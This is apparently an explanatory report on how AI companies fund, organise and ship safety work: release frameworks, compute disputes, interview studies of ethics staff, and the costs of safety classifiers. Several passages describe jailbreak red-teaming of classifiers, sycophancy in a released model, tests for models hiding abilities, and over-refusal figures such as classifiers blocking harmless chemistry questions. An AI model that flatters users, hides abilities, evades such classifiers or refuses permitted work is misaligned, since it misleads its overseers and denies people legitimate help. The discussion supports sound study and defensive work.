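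It is easier to let researchers choose their own projects when they have enough compute, as Shah's team did in 2025. Shah estimated that a staff increase of less than 25% would be about ten times as valuable as the same percentage increase in compute. His researchers' main difficulty was therefore getting enough of their colleagues' time.

### Making safeguards a condition of release

A product manager will want safety research that the next launch depends on, even if they find its theory of change unconvincing. Anthropic created this dependence in September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low.

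The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model would need if it reached each one. Staff then tested new models for those abilities. If a model reached a threshold, or if staff couldn't rule out that it had, Anthropic needed the matching safeguards in place before release. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also promised to pause if it couldn't meet the requirements.

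This created demand for research on tests that could detect the abilities, safeguards against misuse, and ways to make the model's weights harder to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" standard because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. The safeguards included classifiers that screened conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic's researchers had published a method for building such classifiers earlier that year. If they had waited until the tests came back, the product group might not have been allowed to sell the finished model.

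In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the new version would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, called it the most significant update so far. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell short. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also provides for regular Risk Reports, some external review of them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress.

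The change probably weakens one source of funding and strengthens another. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could block a launch, so the product group had a direct reason to care about it. A missed roadmap goal leads to a poor grade, which a busy executive can tolerate. But a roadmap can include research that no current launch needs. The thresholds did little to support such research until a model came close to reaching one.

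Anthropic still matches safeguards to its models' abilities in practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and kept the new structure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 that September, it could reuse the previous model's biological safeguards, so the launch didn't show what the company would do if it had to delay a valuable model while researchers invented new safeguards.

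Google's framework shows how a launch requirement can bring in staff as well as money. Shah and Farquhar write that their team did much of the early work, and that the work has since spread to a "huge number of teams across Google". Few of those people would have joined to pursue a safety researcher's interesting idea. The framework's second version described in much more detail the safeguards for each level of danger. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

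Google sets its warning thresholds below the level at which it thinks a model would be dangerous, so a model can trigger a warning while it is still safe to release. This gives researchers some time to prepare for its successors. The approach works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, which Shah expects.

Shah is nonetheless sceptical of firm commitments. He points out that a few years ago many safety researchers wanted companies to add more writing about AI alignment to their training data, so that models could help with alignment research. The prevailing view now is that companies should filter such material out. A company that had promised to add it would have had to either break the promise or fund the wrong project. He also argues that promises don't bind companies well, since a company that wants to escape one can do so, and he thought Anthropic had been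 right to soften its early wording. Shah is not entirely neutral, because he works for a competitor whose first framework, he says, didn't use the word "commit", but the February revision supports his prediction.

He also objects that a launch requirement can make a test worse, even if it guarantees that the test gets funded. Companies try to launch a model as soon as possible after finishing it, so researchers are under pressure to speed up any test that must happen in between, even when they would learn more from a slower one.

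### Incidents, laws and customers

An incident can change priorities within days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. The company admitted that its launch process had no test for sycophancy and said it would add one. It already had people studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work became part of the launch process only after the incident.

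Public failures don't always have this effect. Shah says that Google DeepMind didn't initially try to stop "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to be a major concern. People published jailbreaks for years during that time, and many took them as proof that companies couldn't control their models. Google DeepMind started working on the problem when more capable models made serious misuse plausible.

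Incidents are also a poor guide to rare dangers. Funding that responds to incidents goes to harms that have already happened and been noticed, but research on a problem that would be catastrophic the first time has to start before it happens.

A law can create demand for safety research in advance. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A product group that wants to sell in Europe therefore needs much of the same research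 that a frontier safety framework calls for, and the company can't rewrite the Act as it can its own framework.

The Act also requires evaluation methods to reflect the state of the art. If researchers publish a better way to test for a danger, a developer may find it harder to defend its old test. So safety research can create demand for more safety research, including at companies that didn't pay for the original work.

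Customers can set conditions too. A bank might refuse to let an AI agent read its email until the developer can show how the agent deals with instructions hidden in a message. The product group would then have a deadline for doing this if it wanted to make the sale. But the bank would be paying to protect itself, and it has little reason to ask for research on harms that would fall mainly on other people.

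### Executives and the 20% promise

Executives can skip this process and assign the resources themselves, as OpenAI's did when they announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The promise didn't cover compute the company acquired later. The compute was also meant for work on the problem, not only for the new team. That team was the main bet, but OpenAI expected many others to contribute.

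Made-up numbers show how differently the promise could be read. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its supply doubled every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. If the promise meant 20 units every year, superalignment's share would fall from 20% to 2.5%. If it meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years, the share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

The team didn't know which reading of the 20% promise was right. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, and that it could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. But all of them said the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

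They described a fairly ordinary budget process. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far smaller than the promise implied. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but senior staff routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

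Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported some of their account on the record, writing after he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and Altman soon returned, but another said that the problems had been there from the beginning. Sutskever, who never came back to work after that dispute, had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, according to the sources.

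There is strong evidence that the team got much less than it expected. It is less clear that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the promise had three years left to run when the company dissolved the team, and spending by other teams might have counted toward it. Because the promise was so vague, the researchers had little to appeal to when someone refused a request. A useful promise would have specified an amount for each quarter, which teams' spending counted, and who could overrule a refusal.

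In the February Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) reported a broader dispute about resources at OpenAI. Ten current and former employees said in interviews that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those working on other kinds of model often got nothing, or too little to test whether an idea worked. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released the competing model Gemini 3.

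Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment", and that researchers were exploring questions beyond any single product in hundreds of projects they had started themselves. He also said that putting research into use improved the science by speeding up feedback.

Both accounts could be true. Long-term research could lose a lot of compute and still have more than half of the total, and neither side published figures. Whether they conflict also depends on what OpenAI counts as foundational. Research on better ways to train language models can be long-term work and also help ChatGPT, while a project on a different kind of system might lose its funding without changing Chen's total much.

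The best-documented refusal involved a project outside safety. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data. People close to him told Criddle that the company's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and compute. The decision wasn't entirely about products. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising, so a manager under no commercial pressure might have made the same decision.

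Safety researchers' projects compete in the same system. A proposal to monitor ChatGPT's reasoning may do well because it fits OpenAI's main bet, while one about a kind of AI that the company doesn't plan to build would probably struggle. Even a high-priority job may not be manageable. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, and two people familiar with her departure said the mission was "impossible".

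Executives can also support safety research for years. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, well before there was much commercial reason for one. Steady support may help researchers more than a large pledge, because it lets them hire people and start projects that take several years.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has enough staff and compute for one of three projects. The first would reduce mistakes in the next release's filter for dangerous biology questions. The second would look for ways to tell whether a model is hiding abilities during tests. The third is mathematical research on how people could oversee systems much more capable than themselves. A committee scores each project from 0 to 10 on importance, on how much it gains from being done in an AI company, and on usefulness to the next release. The committee then tries three sets of weights for these criteria.

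| | Importance | Lab advantage | Next release | Total: importance only | Total: weights 50/40/10 | Total: weights 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology filter** | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4.0 | 5.3 | **7.4** |
| **Hidden abilities** | 8 | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | **8.0** | 5.8 |
| **Oversight theory** | 10 | 2 | 1 | **10.0** | 5.9 | 3.0 |

Each set of weights produces a different winner, even though the projects' scores stay the same. Under the last set, the filter scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4. If the committee always splits the remaining weight equally between importance and lab advantage, the filter beats the work on hidden abilities once the next release counts for more than about 41%. The theory project comes last once that weight exceeds about 11%, so even a mild preference for product work is enough to keep it from being chosen.

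People can also dispute the scores. If a persuasive product manager gets the filter's importance raised from 4 to 6, the filter needs a release weight of only 33% to win. Importance is the easiest of the three scores to dispute, because the committee will soon learn from a launch whether the filter was useful but may never learn how much the theory mattered.

Shah instead asks whether Google DeepMind will want to use a result at some point, which is a much easier test to pass than usefulness to the next release. A project needs to pass only one of his two tests. The filter and the work on hidden abilities would probably both pass, and he would then rank the work on hidden abilities higher because it is more important. The theory project might fail both tests, in which case he would be more likely to suggest an outside collaboration than to give it a low score.

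The committee has also left out each project's chance of success. Shah and Farquhar say that projects on testing a model's alignment are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are fairly easy, but it is unclear how much they help with the worst risks. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be very valuable, but nobody knows how to build one. If the work on hidden abilities had only a one-in-four chance of succeeding and the filter was almost certain to work, a committee might be right to prefer the filter even if it didn't care about the release date.

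A launch requirement would take priority over the scores. If the company's framework required a better filter before the model could ship, the company would staff the filter first, and the other two projects would compete for the remaining staff.

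## How do research and product staff work together in practice?

After a company funds a safety project, the researchers still need help from product staff, who control the data, the test systems and the launch date. Most evidence on how the two groups work together comes from people in responsible AI. Many work on fairness, which concerns whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others.

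### What 161 studies report

Deng and colleagues collected much of this evidence in their review of 161 studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "interview". Searches of databases covering other disciplines returned too many papers to check, so they looked at only the first 300 results for each query. Finally, they followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that contained evidence gathered from people working on AI in industry.

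The 106 papers that used interviews averaged 27 participants each. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. The field therefore has a lot of evidence about what practitioners say but very little about which changes to a company's routines would have an effect.

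More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and launching AI systems. Model or product teams often set the timetable and budget for this work, which leaves practitioners time for only a superficial test. Managers assign engineers to the model first, and leaders object when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find it even harder to prioritize the work.

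That count measures how often researchers have heard the complaint, not how many companies have the problem, because a paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of a thousand people. We might also expect responsible AI staff to say that their work deserves more resources. But the complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025 among people in many jobs, so it is probably more than one group's grievance.

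The review also found signs of progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing often happened because one employee cared about it or because the public had already found a fault. Since 2023, more practitioners have described specialist jobs, regularly used tools and established testing procedures. Some now have documentation among their performance targets. Much of this comparison is between different people at different companies, so some of the improvement may reflect who agreed to talk. A study by Vaast avoids that problem because it is based on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that AI ethics had come to matter more.

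Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met its criteria. Because Microsoft sells AI products, the affiliation is a reason to examine the review's account of progress more closely. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding about low priority, since that finding doesn't make anyone in the industry look good.

### Responsibility without authority

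Three interview studies from between 2019 and 2023 show how this low priority affects daily work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. One recalled that raising a new problem led to the question "Whose job is this?" Several organisations created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch.

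Rakova and colleagues distinguished between common practices, emerging ones and what people hoped for. Organisations commonly acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. A few had begun to review systems before launch and to share responsibility among several teams. Most interviewees hoped that every new feature would eventually need a responsible AI review before release. At a later workshop, several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to have the power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

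By 2022 official ethics jobs were more common, but they came with little power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed these workers and agreed with their aims. But the workers couldn't require anyone to change a product, so they had to win over each team separately. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" for this reason.

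Many of them said that their main problem was a lack of support from the company's leaders. Launch dates were another obstacle. Product teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when a suggestion to collect different data was almost useless. Company targets also rewarded revenue and use, while the benefit of an ethics intervention was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade others, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

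Ali and colleagues also spoke to four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One, a director, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that launches already went through a review and that fairness problems rarely came up. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This suggests that a general launch review can reassure a manager even when it doesn't cover the problems outsiders complain about.

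For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in 2023. Some companies had introduced compulsory reviews before release, and their ethics staff had built tests that many products could share. The staff still had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One team got a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but found it harder to get anyone to act on the results.

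A measurement rarely interferes with a product team's plans, but a repair may take up engineers' time, delay the launch or remove a feature. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the shipping date recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist still thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also had to consider the model's cost and its benefits to users.

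### How responsibility falls between groups

The researchers who invent a method often have even less influence over its use. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers, nearly all at technology companies, in the summer of 2023. Many believed their work affected society only if it became part of a product, and some saw little need to think about harm unless a product team planned to use their work.

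Even researchers who worked closely with product teams often didn't know what would happen to their results. One, who worked on making mobile apps accessible, said non-disclosure agreements between teams could hide whether a product would use the research. Another said that once a product team takes over, "you basically lose control." Many of the researchers concluded that the product team should be responsible for assessing harm.

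It is reasonable, up to a point, to hold the product team responsible for how research is used, because that team chooses the users, the setting and the safeguards. It would be unfair to blame a researcher for a use that nobody mentioned. But the researcher may know about weaknesses that the product team doesn't. One group of researchers wrote a paper explaining the limitations of models that describe images. By the time they published it, the product team had already built their research into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

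Ali and colleagues found that some product staff saw ethics concerns as somebody else's problem and tried to give all the work to the ethics team, even when only the product team understood the model. Many of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as providing information, which left the decision with the product team.

Suppose a researcher builds a model that describes photographs for blind people and notices that it often misdescribes people in wheelchairs. She expects the product team to check this before launch. The product manager assumes that the ethics reviewers will raise any serious problem. The reviewers report a higher error rate for these photographs and leave the decision to the manager, who sees one disappointing number among dozens and launches on time. Each could honestly say that someone else was responsible. None of the studies followed a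 single project through all three groups, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

Some warnings never reach the product team. A junior researcher in Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan's study worried that people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but said nothing because the manager was excited about it. All but two of the 25 researchers confused harm from the finished technology with the ethics of conducting research. When asked how the team had assessed harm to society, one described protecting the privacy of its study participants. A researcher who makes this mistake may believe the team has already assessed the harm.

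Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan designed a template to help researchers consider the possible uses of their work, the people it could affect, the likely harms and some remedies. This could help with the confusion, but researchers still wouldn't learn what a product team is planning. One participant wanted to attend early meetings about how the product would use the research, which would address the problem more directly. A company could also make one person responsible for each known weakness before launch.

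The gap can be wider when one company builds a model and another turns it into a service. Deng and colleagues note in their review that the model's developer may never see how people use the service, while the service's developer may not know how the model came to behave as it does. Staff at the two companies also can't easily sit in on each other's meetings.

### Persuading a product team

Staff without authority have developed several ways to get product teams to act. They often start by finding a sponsor. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave would identify the most influential people on a product team. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew its members to decide who should attend when he presented his results. Support from senior leaders can make a bigger difference. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had started with voluntary reviews and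 spent their time chasing product teams to take part. With leaders' support, the reviews later became compulsory.

A sponsor can help only while they remain interested, employed and influential. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part in the study. Searching for sponsors also takes time away from testing and repairs. A worker who will need an engineer's goodwill later may hesitate to press an unwelcome point. One interviewee described having to message engineers often enough to make progress, but not too often.

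Another tactic is to attach the work to an existing review. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. The company already required every product team to answer ten privacy questions before a launch, so the data scientist worked with the privacy team to add fairness questions to the form. Nobody then needed to persuade product teams to answer them. People from other teams later began asking to work on fairness.

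The study calls this "piggybacking". The data scientist doubted it could last without more support from senior leaders. Product teams can answer extra questions without changing anything. Fairness and privacy can also conflict, since a test for racial bias may require information about race that a privacy team would rather not collect. Small companies may have no suitable review to join, and everyone in the study who had piggybacked on a privacy review worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees.

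Practitioners also describe their findings in terms that product staff already use. A product manager in the same study turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations. The team examined how often the model gave false alarms or missed cases in each intended use, then agreed on what the product required and how the engineers would meet it. The manager also scored features from 1 to 10 on criteria such as fairness analysis, because engineers dislike low scores. One interviewee of Ali and colleagues very rarely used words such as "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product".

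When a research concern is restated as a product metric, the reason for doing the work can be lost. Suppose a customer service chatbot answers 95% of questions in English correctly but only 80% in Welsh, and 2% of questions are in Welsh. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 80 = 94.7%. Making it as accurate in Welsh as in English would raise that figure by only 0.3 percentage points. A product manager who sees only overall accuracy could reasonably choose almost any other improvement, even though the chatbot gets one in five Welsh questions wrong.

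Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to justify work that would help a small group of users or improve a little-used part of a product. For example, an engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because there was too little of this content for the change to affect the team's main goals.

Relying on numbers can also lead people to expect certainty that nobody can provide. Engineers asked one interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study whether a fairness score should be 80% or 85%, and often there was no legal standard or clear answer. An intern at another company had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more money than restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence while he worked there.

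Someone also has to translate between research and product staff. A machine learning engineer in Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' study wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and the company adopted it as standard training for new employees. Most organisations didn't count fairness work in annual evaluations, so people could get little credit from managers for work their colleagues relied on.

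Citing regulation is probably the strongest tactic. An ethics worker identifies a relevant law and asks the company's lawyers what it requires, and the product team then treats the work as necessary for the launch. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that one lawyer could override any amount of executive disagreement. Customer demand can have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues' review describes companies that gave more support to work on explaining AI decisions once customers visibly asked for it. When neither the law nor customers required the work, some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if an investigative news organisation found out.

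Companies set aside work that these arguments don't support. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had worked on explaining AI systems to users before the team moved to legal compliance. The interviewee thought the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products. A product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it carried no legal risk and would seriously harm the product's results.

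The review also warns that business arguments can reduce responsible AI to branding. It cites studies of companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harm. This could happen even if everyone starts with good intentions. If a company funds the work to protect its reputation, publishing a set of principles may do that as well as fixing the harm would, and cost less. An ethics worker who has argued that fairness increases sales will also be in a weak position if a test shows that it doesn't.

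Practitioners who use these tactics know their drawbacks, and refusing to use them might leave a fault in the product. The safest course is probably to keep separate records of the argument that persuaded the product team and the harm the work was supposed to prevent. Staff could then check whether the harm had fallen as well as whether the product team was satisfied.

### What interviews can show

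Interviews are a good way to discover informal work. A company's published policy would not show that its fairness review began as a few questions on somebody else's form. Interviews can also show why people kept quiet, which a record of formal objections can't. They are much weaker evidence that a tactic changed a product, because the person judging its success is usually the one who tried it.

These studies also depend on who will talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive workplaces are probably underrepresented. Every participant in Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' study had already worked on fairness. Product managers with no interest in the subject are almost absent from these studies. If one of them rejected a proposal because the test was poor,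 an interviewer would probably hear about it as another example of resistance.

These findings may not fully apply to frontier AI companies. Deng and colleagues reviewed mostly studies of systems that classify or predict, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that need more study. Safety researchers at these companies may have more authority than the ethics workers in the interviews, because a frontier safety framework can make their work a condition of launch. They may also be closer to the product, since the people who train a new model create most of what the company will sell.

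Appeals to product quality or customer demand also work less well for the gravest risks, while laws and launch requirements matter more. A user who gets worse answers from an unfair model can complain, and fixing the model makes the product better for that user. But a user who gets a model's help building a weapon has gotten what he wanted, and the people in danger may never have used the model.

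Other findings probably do apply to frontier companies. These companies also have launch deadlines, and a reorganisation like those at OpenAI and Google in 2026 can separate a researcher from the colleagues who used to listen. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on generative AI, said their companies had known before launch about certain faults that later made the news, but had not prioritised fixing them.

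Newer studies are beginning to interview people who could describe how research and product staff work together. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with people who attack generative AI systems to find their faults (red teaming), and it covers their relations with colleagues. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on anonymous interviews with research scientists at frontier companies, including questions about decisions to deploy AI. The main subject was the automation of AI research, but scientists willing to discuss that might also describe what happens when they take a safety problem to a product team.

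## What must change before a safety method can run in a product?

A product team may want a safety method but be unable to use the version that researchers tested. For example, researchers can test whether a classifier recognises requests for help with chemical weapons by giving it a few thousand labelled examples and counting its mistakes. The product team needs to know whether the classifier can check every request without slowing the service, block almost no harmless requests, handle a conversation as long as a novel, and still work when the model changes in three months. Staff may also have to build and maintain it without reading customers' private conversations.

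A product usually needs simpler output from a safety method than a researcher would want. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier that anyone can download, is built on rules that divide content into thousands of subcategories, which its developers use to create training examples and trace mistakes. When the classifier runs, it returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the highest-scoring policy category. That is enough for the product to allow the request, block it, send it elsewhere or ask for a review.

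### Five limits

The simplest safeguard would be a second large model that reads every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of the service if the second model were as capable as the first. A safeguard can also add delay. Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a safeguard that waits for the full answer makes the user wait too. It can run in the background instead, but then it may finish after the user has read the answer.

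According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower reasoning model should assess, and sometimes runs that model in the background. But companies accept large overheads for some risks. For example, OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the publicly released version uses tools, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of computing power.

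False refusals annoy customers, and people who work in sensitive fields get more of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If the update didn't also let more dangerous requests through, most of the earlier switches were probably unnecessary.

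Safety benchmarks often consist of short, separate questions, but real conversations can be very long. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 14,000 words. Users also paste in whole codebases, switch languages and approach a subject over several turns.

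Companies replace their models often, and their safety methods need work each time. A probe reads one model's internal signals, so a new model needs a new probe. Staff can keep a classifier that reads only text, but they have to test it again because the new model behaves differently. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen the same biological sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless ones, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. These models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update, but it does show that one model's refusal rate can be a poor guide to another's.

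The rules that a safety method enforces also change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Blocking a request to find vulnerabilities could therefore have been correct in June but a false alarm in September.

Privacy limits what researchers can learn from how people use a product. They would learn the most about false refusals by reading real conversations, but the company may have promised customers not to keep those conversations. Sharma and colleagues got their harmless training examples from contractors instead of users. Kramár and colleagues used real traffic after removing personal information. Anthropic is introducing a system for business customers that stores the data its safeguards need in cloud storage the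 customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retained, which protects their privacy but makes it harder to find out later why a filter blocked something.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A classifier that flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

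Precision is the share of alarms that are true. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags, then:

precision = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In this example, precision is 95 / (95 + 10,000), or about 0.9%. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would raise 950 true alarms and about one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9%. Precision is higher on the benchmark because harmful requests are 50,000 times as common there as on the service.

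The formula also shows which improvements a product team will ask for. A classifier that caught every harmful request would raise five more true alarms a day, while one that cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise about 9,000 fewer false ones. Most product teams would choose the second, although the five harmful requests it would still miss each day might matter more if they concerned a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

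A company can reduce false alarms by running a second, more careful check only on the requests the first check flags. Suppose the second check flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, and costs 100 times as much per request as the first.

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests flagged** | 95 | about 86 |
| **Harmful requests missed** | 5 | about 14 |
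| **Harmless requests flagged** | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| **Precision** | 0.9% | 46% |
| **Cost (first check = 1 per request)** | 10 million | 11 million |

Running the second check on every request would use 1 billion units, about 90 times as much as running it only on flagged ones. But using two checks gives a harmful request two chances to get through. The company can partly offset this by making the first check more sensitive. If the first check flagged 5% of harmless requests, the total would rise to about 60 million units, still only 6% of what it would take to run the second check on everything.

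The second check may wrongly flag more than the assumed 1% of harmless requests. The harmless requests that the first check wrongly flags are likely to be difficult ones, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases, and the second check may wrongly flag them for the same reason. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, there would be about 2,000 false alarms a day and precision would be only 4%. So it helps if the two checks make different mistakes.

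The precision a company needs depends on what it does after an alarm. Low precision may be tolerable if the user gets an answer from a weaker model, but not if the company closes the account. People may also have to review the alarms. At three minutes per alarm, this would take about 505 hours a day with the first check alone and about nine hours a day with both checks together.

### Constitutional Classifiers

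The weapons filters that Anthropic launched with Claude Opus 4 are called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write requests and answers about the subjects on the list, then translated and paraphrased them for variety. They used the results to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Without examples of permitted subjects in the training data, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false alarms.

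The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a flaw that a benchmark containing only attacks would have missed.

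For the next version, the researchers trained smaller classifiers, added many more harmless examples and adjusted the thresholds. They also limited the restricted subjects to chemical weapons. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points. The researchers estimated from API prices that it would add 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

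Part of the fall in refusals came from using a narrower constitution. With the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved methods had a false refusal rate of about 1.74%. The average of 0.38% also understates the effect on people interested in chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' harmless chemistry questions and 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level benchmark.

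The researchers also gave up some accuracy so that users could see answers as the model wrote them. They had a more accurate design for the output classifier, but chose one that could easily give a score after every token. They then had to check whether it stopped harmful answers in time, which a test on finished answers wouldn't show. In about 1.2% of attempted jailbreaks, some harmful information appeared before the classifier stopped the answer. In the earlier prototype, a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so a company has to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

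A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor that needed much less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, which caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then added a small classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The small classifier could be oversensitive because the exchanges it flagged were checked again rather than refused immediately.

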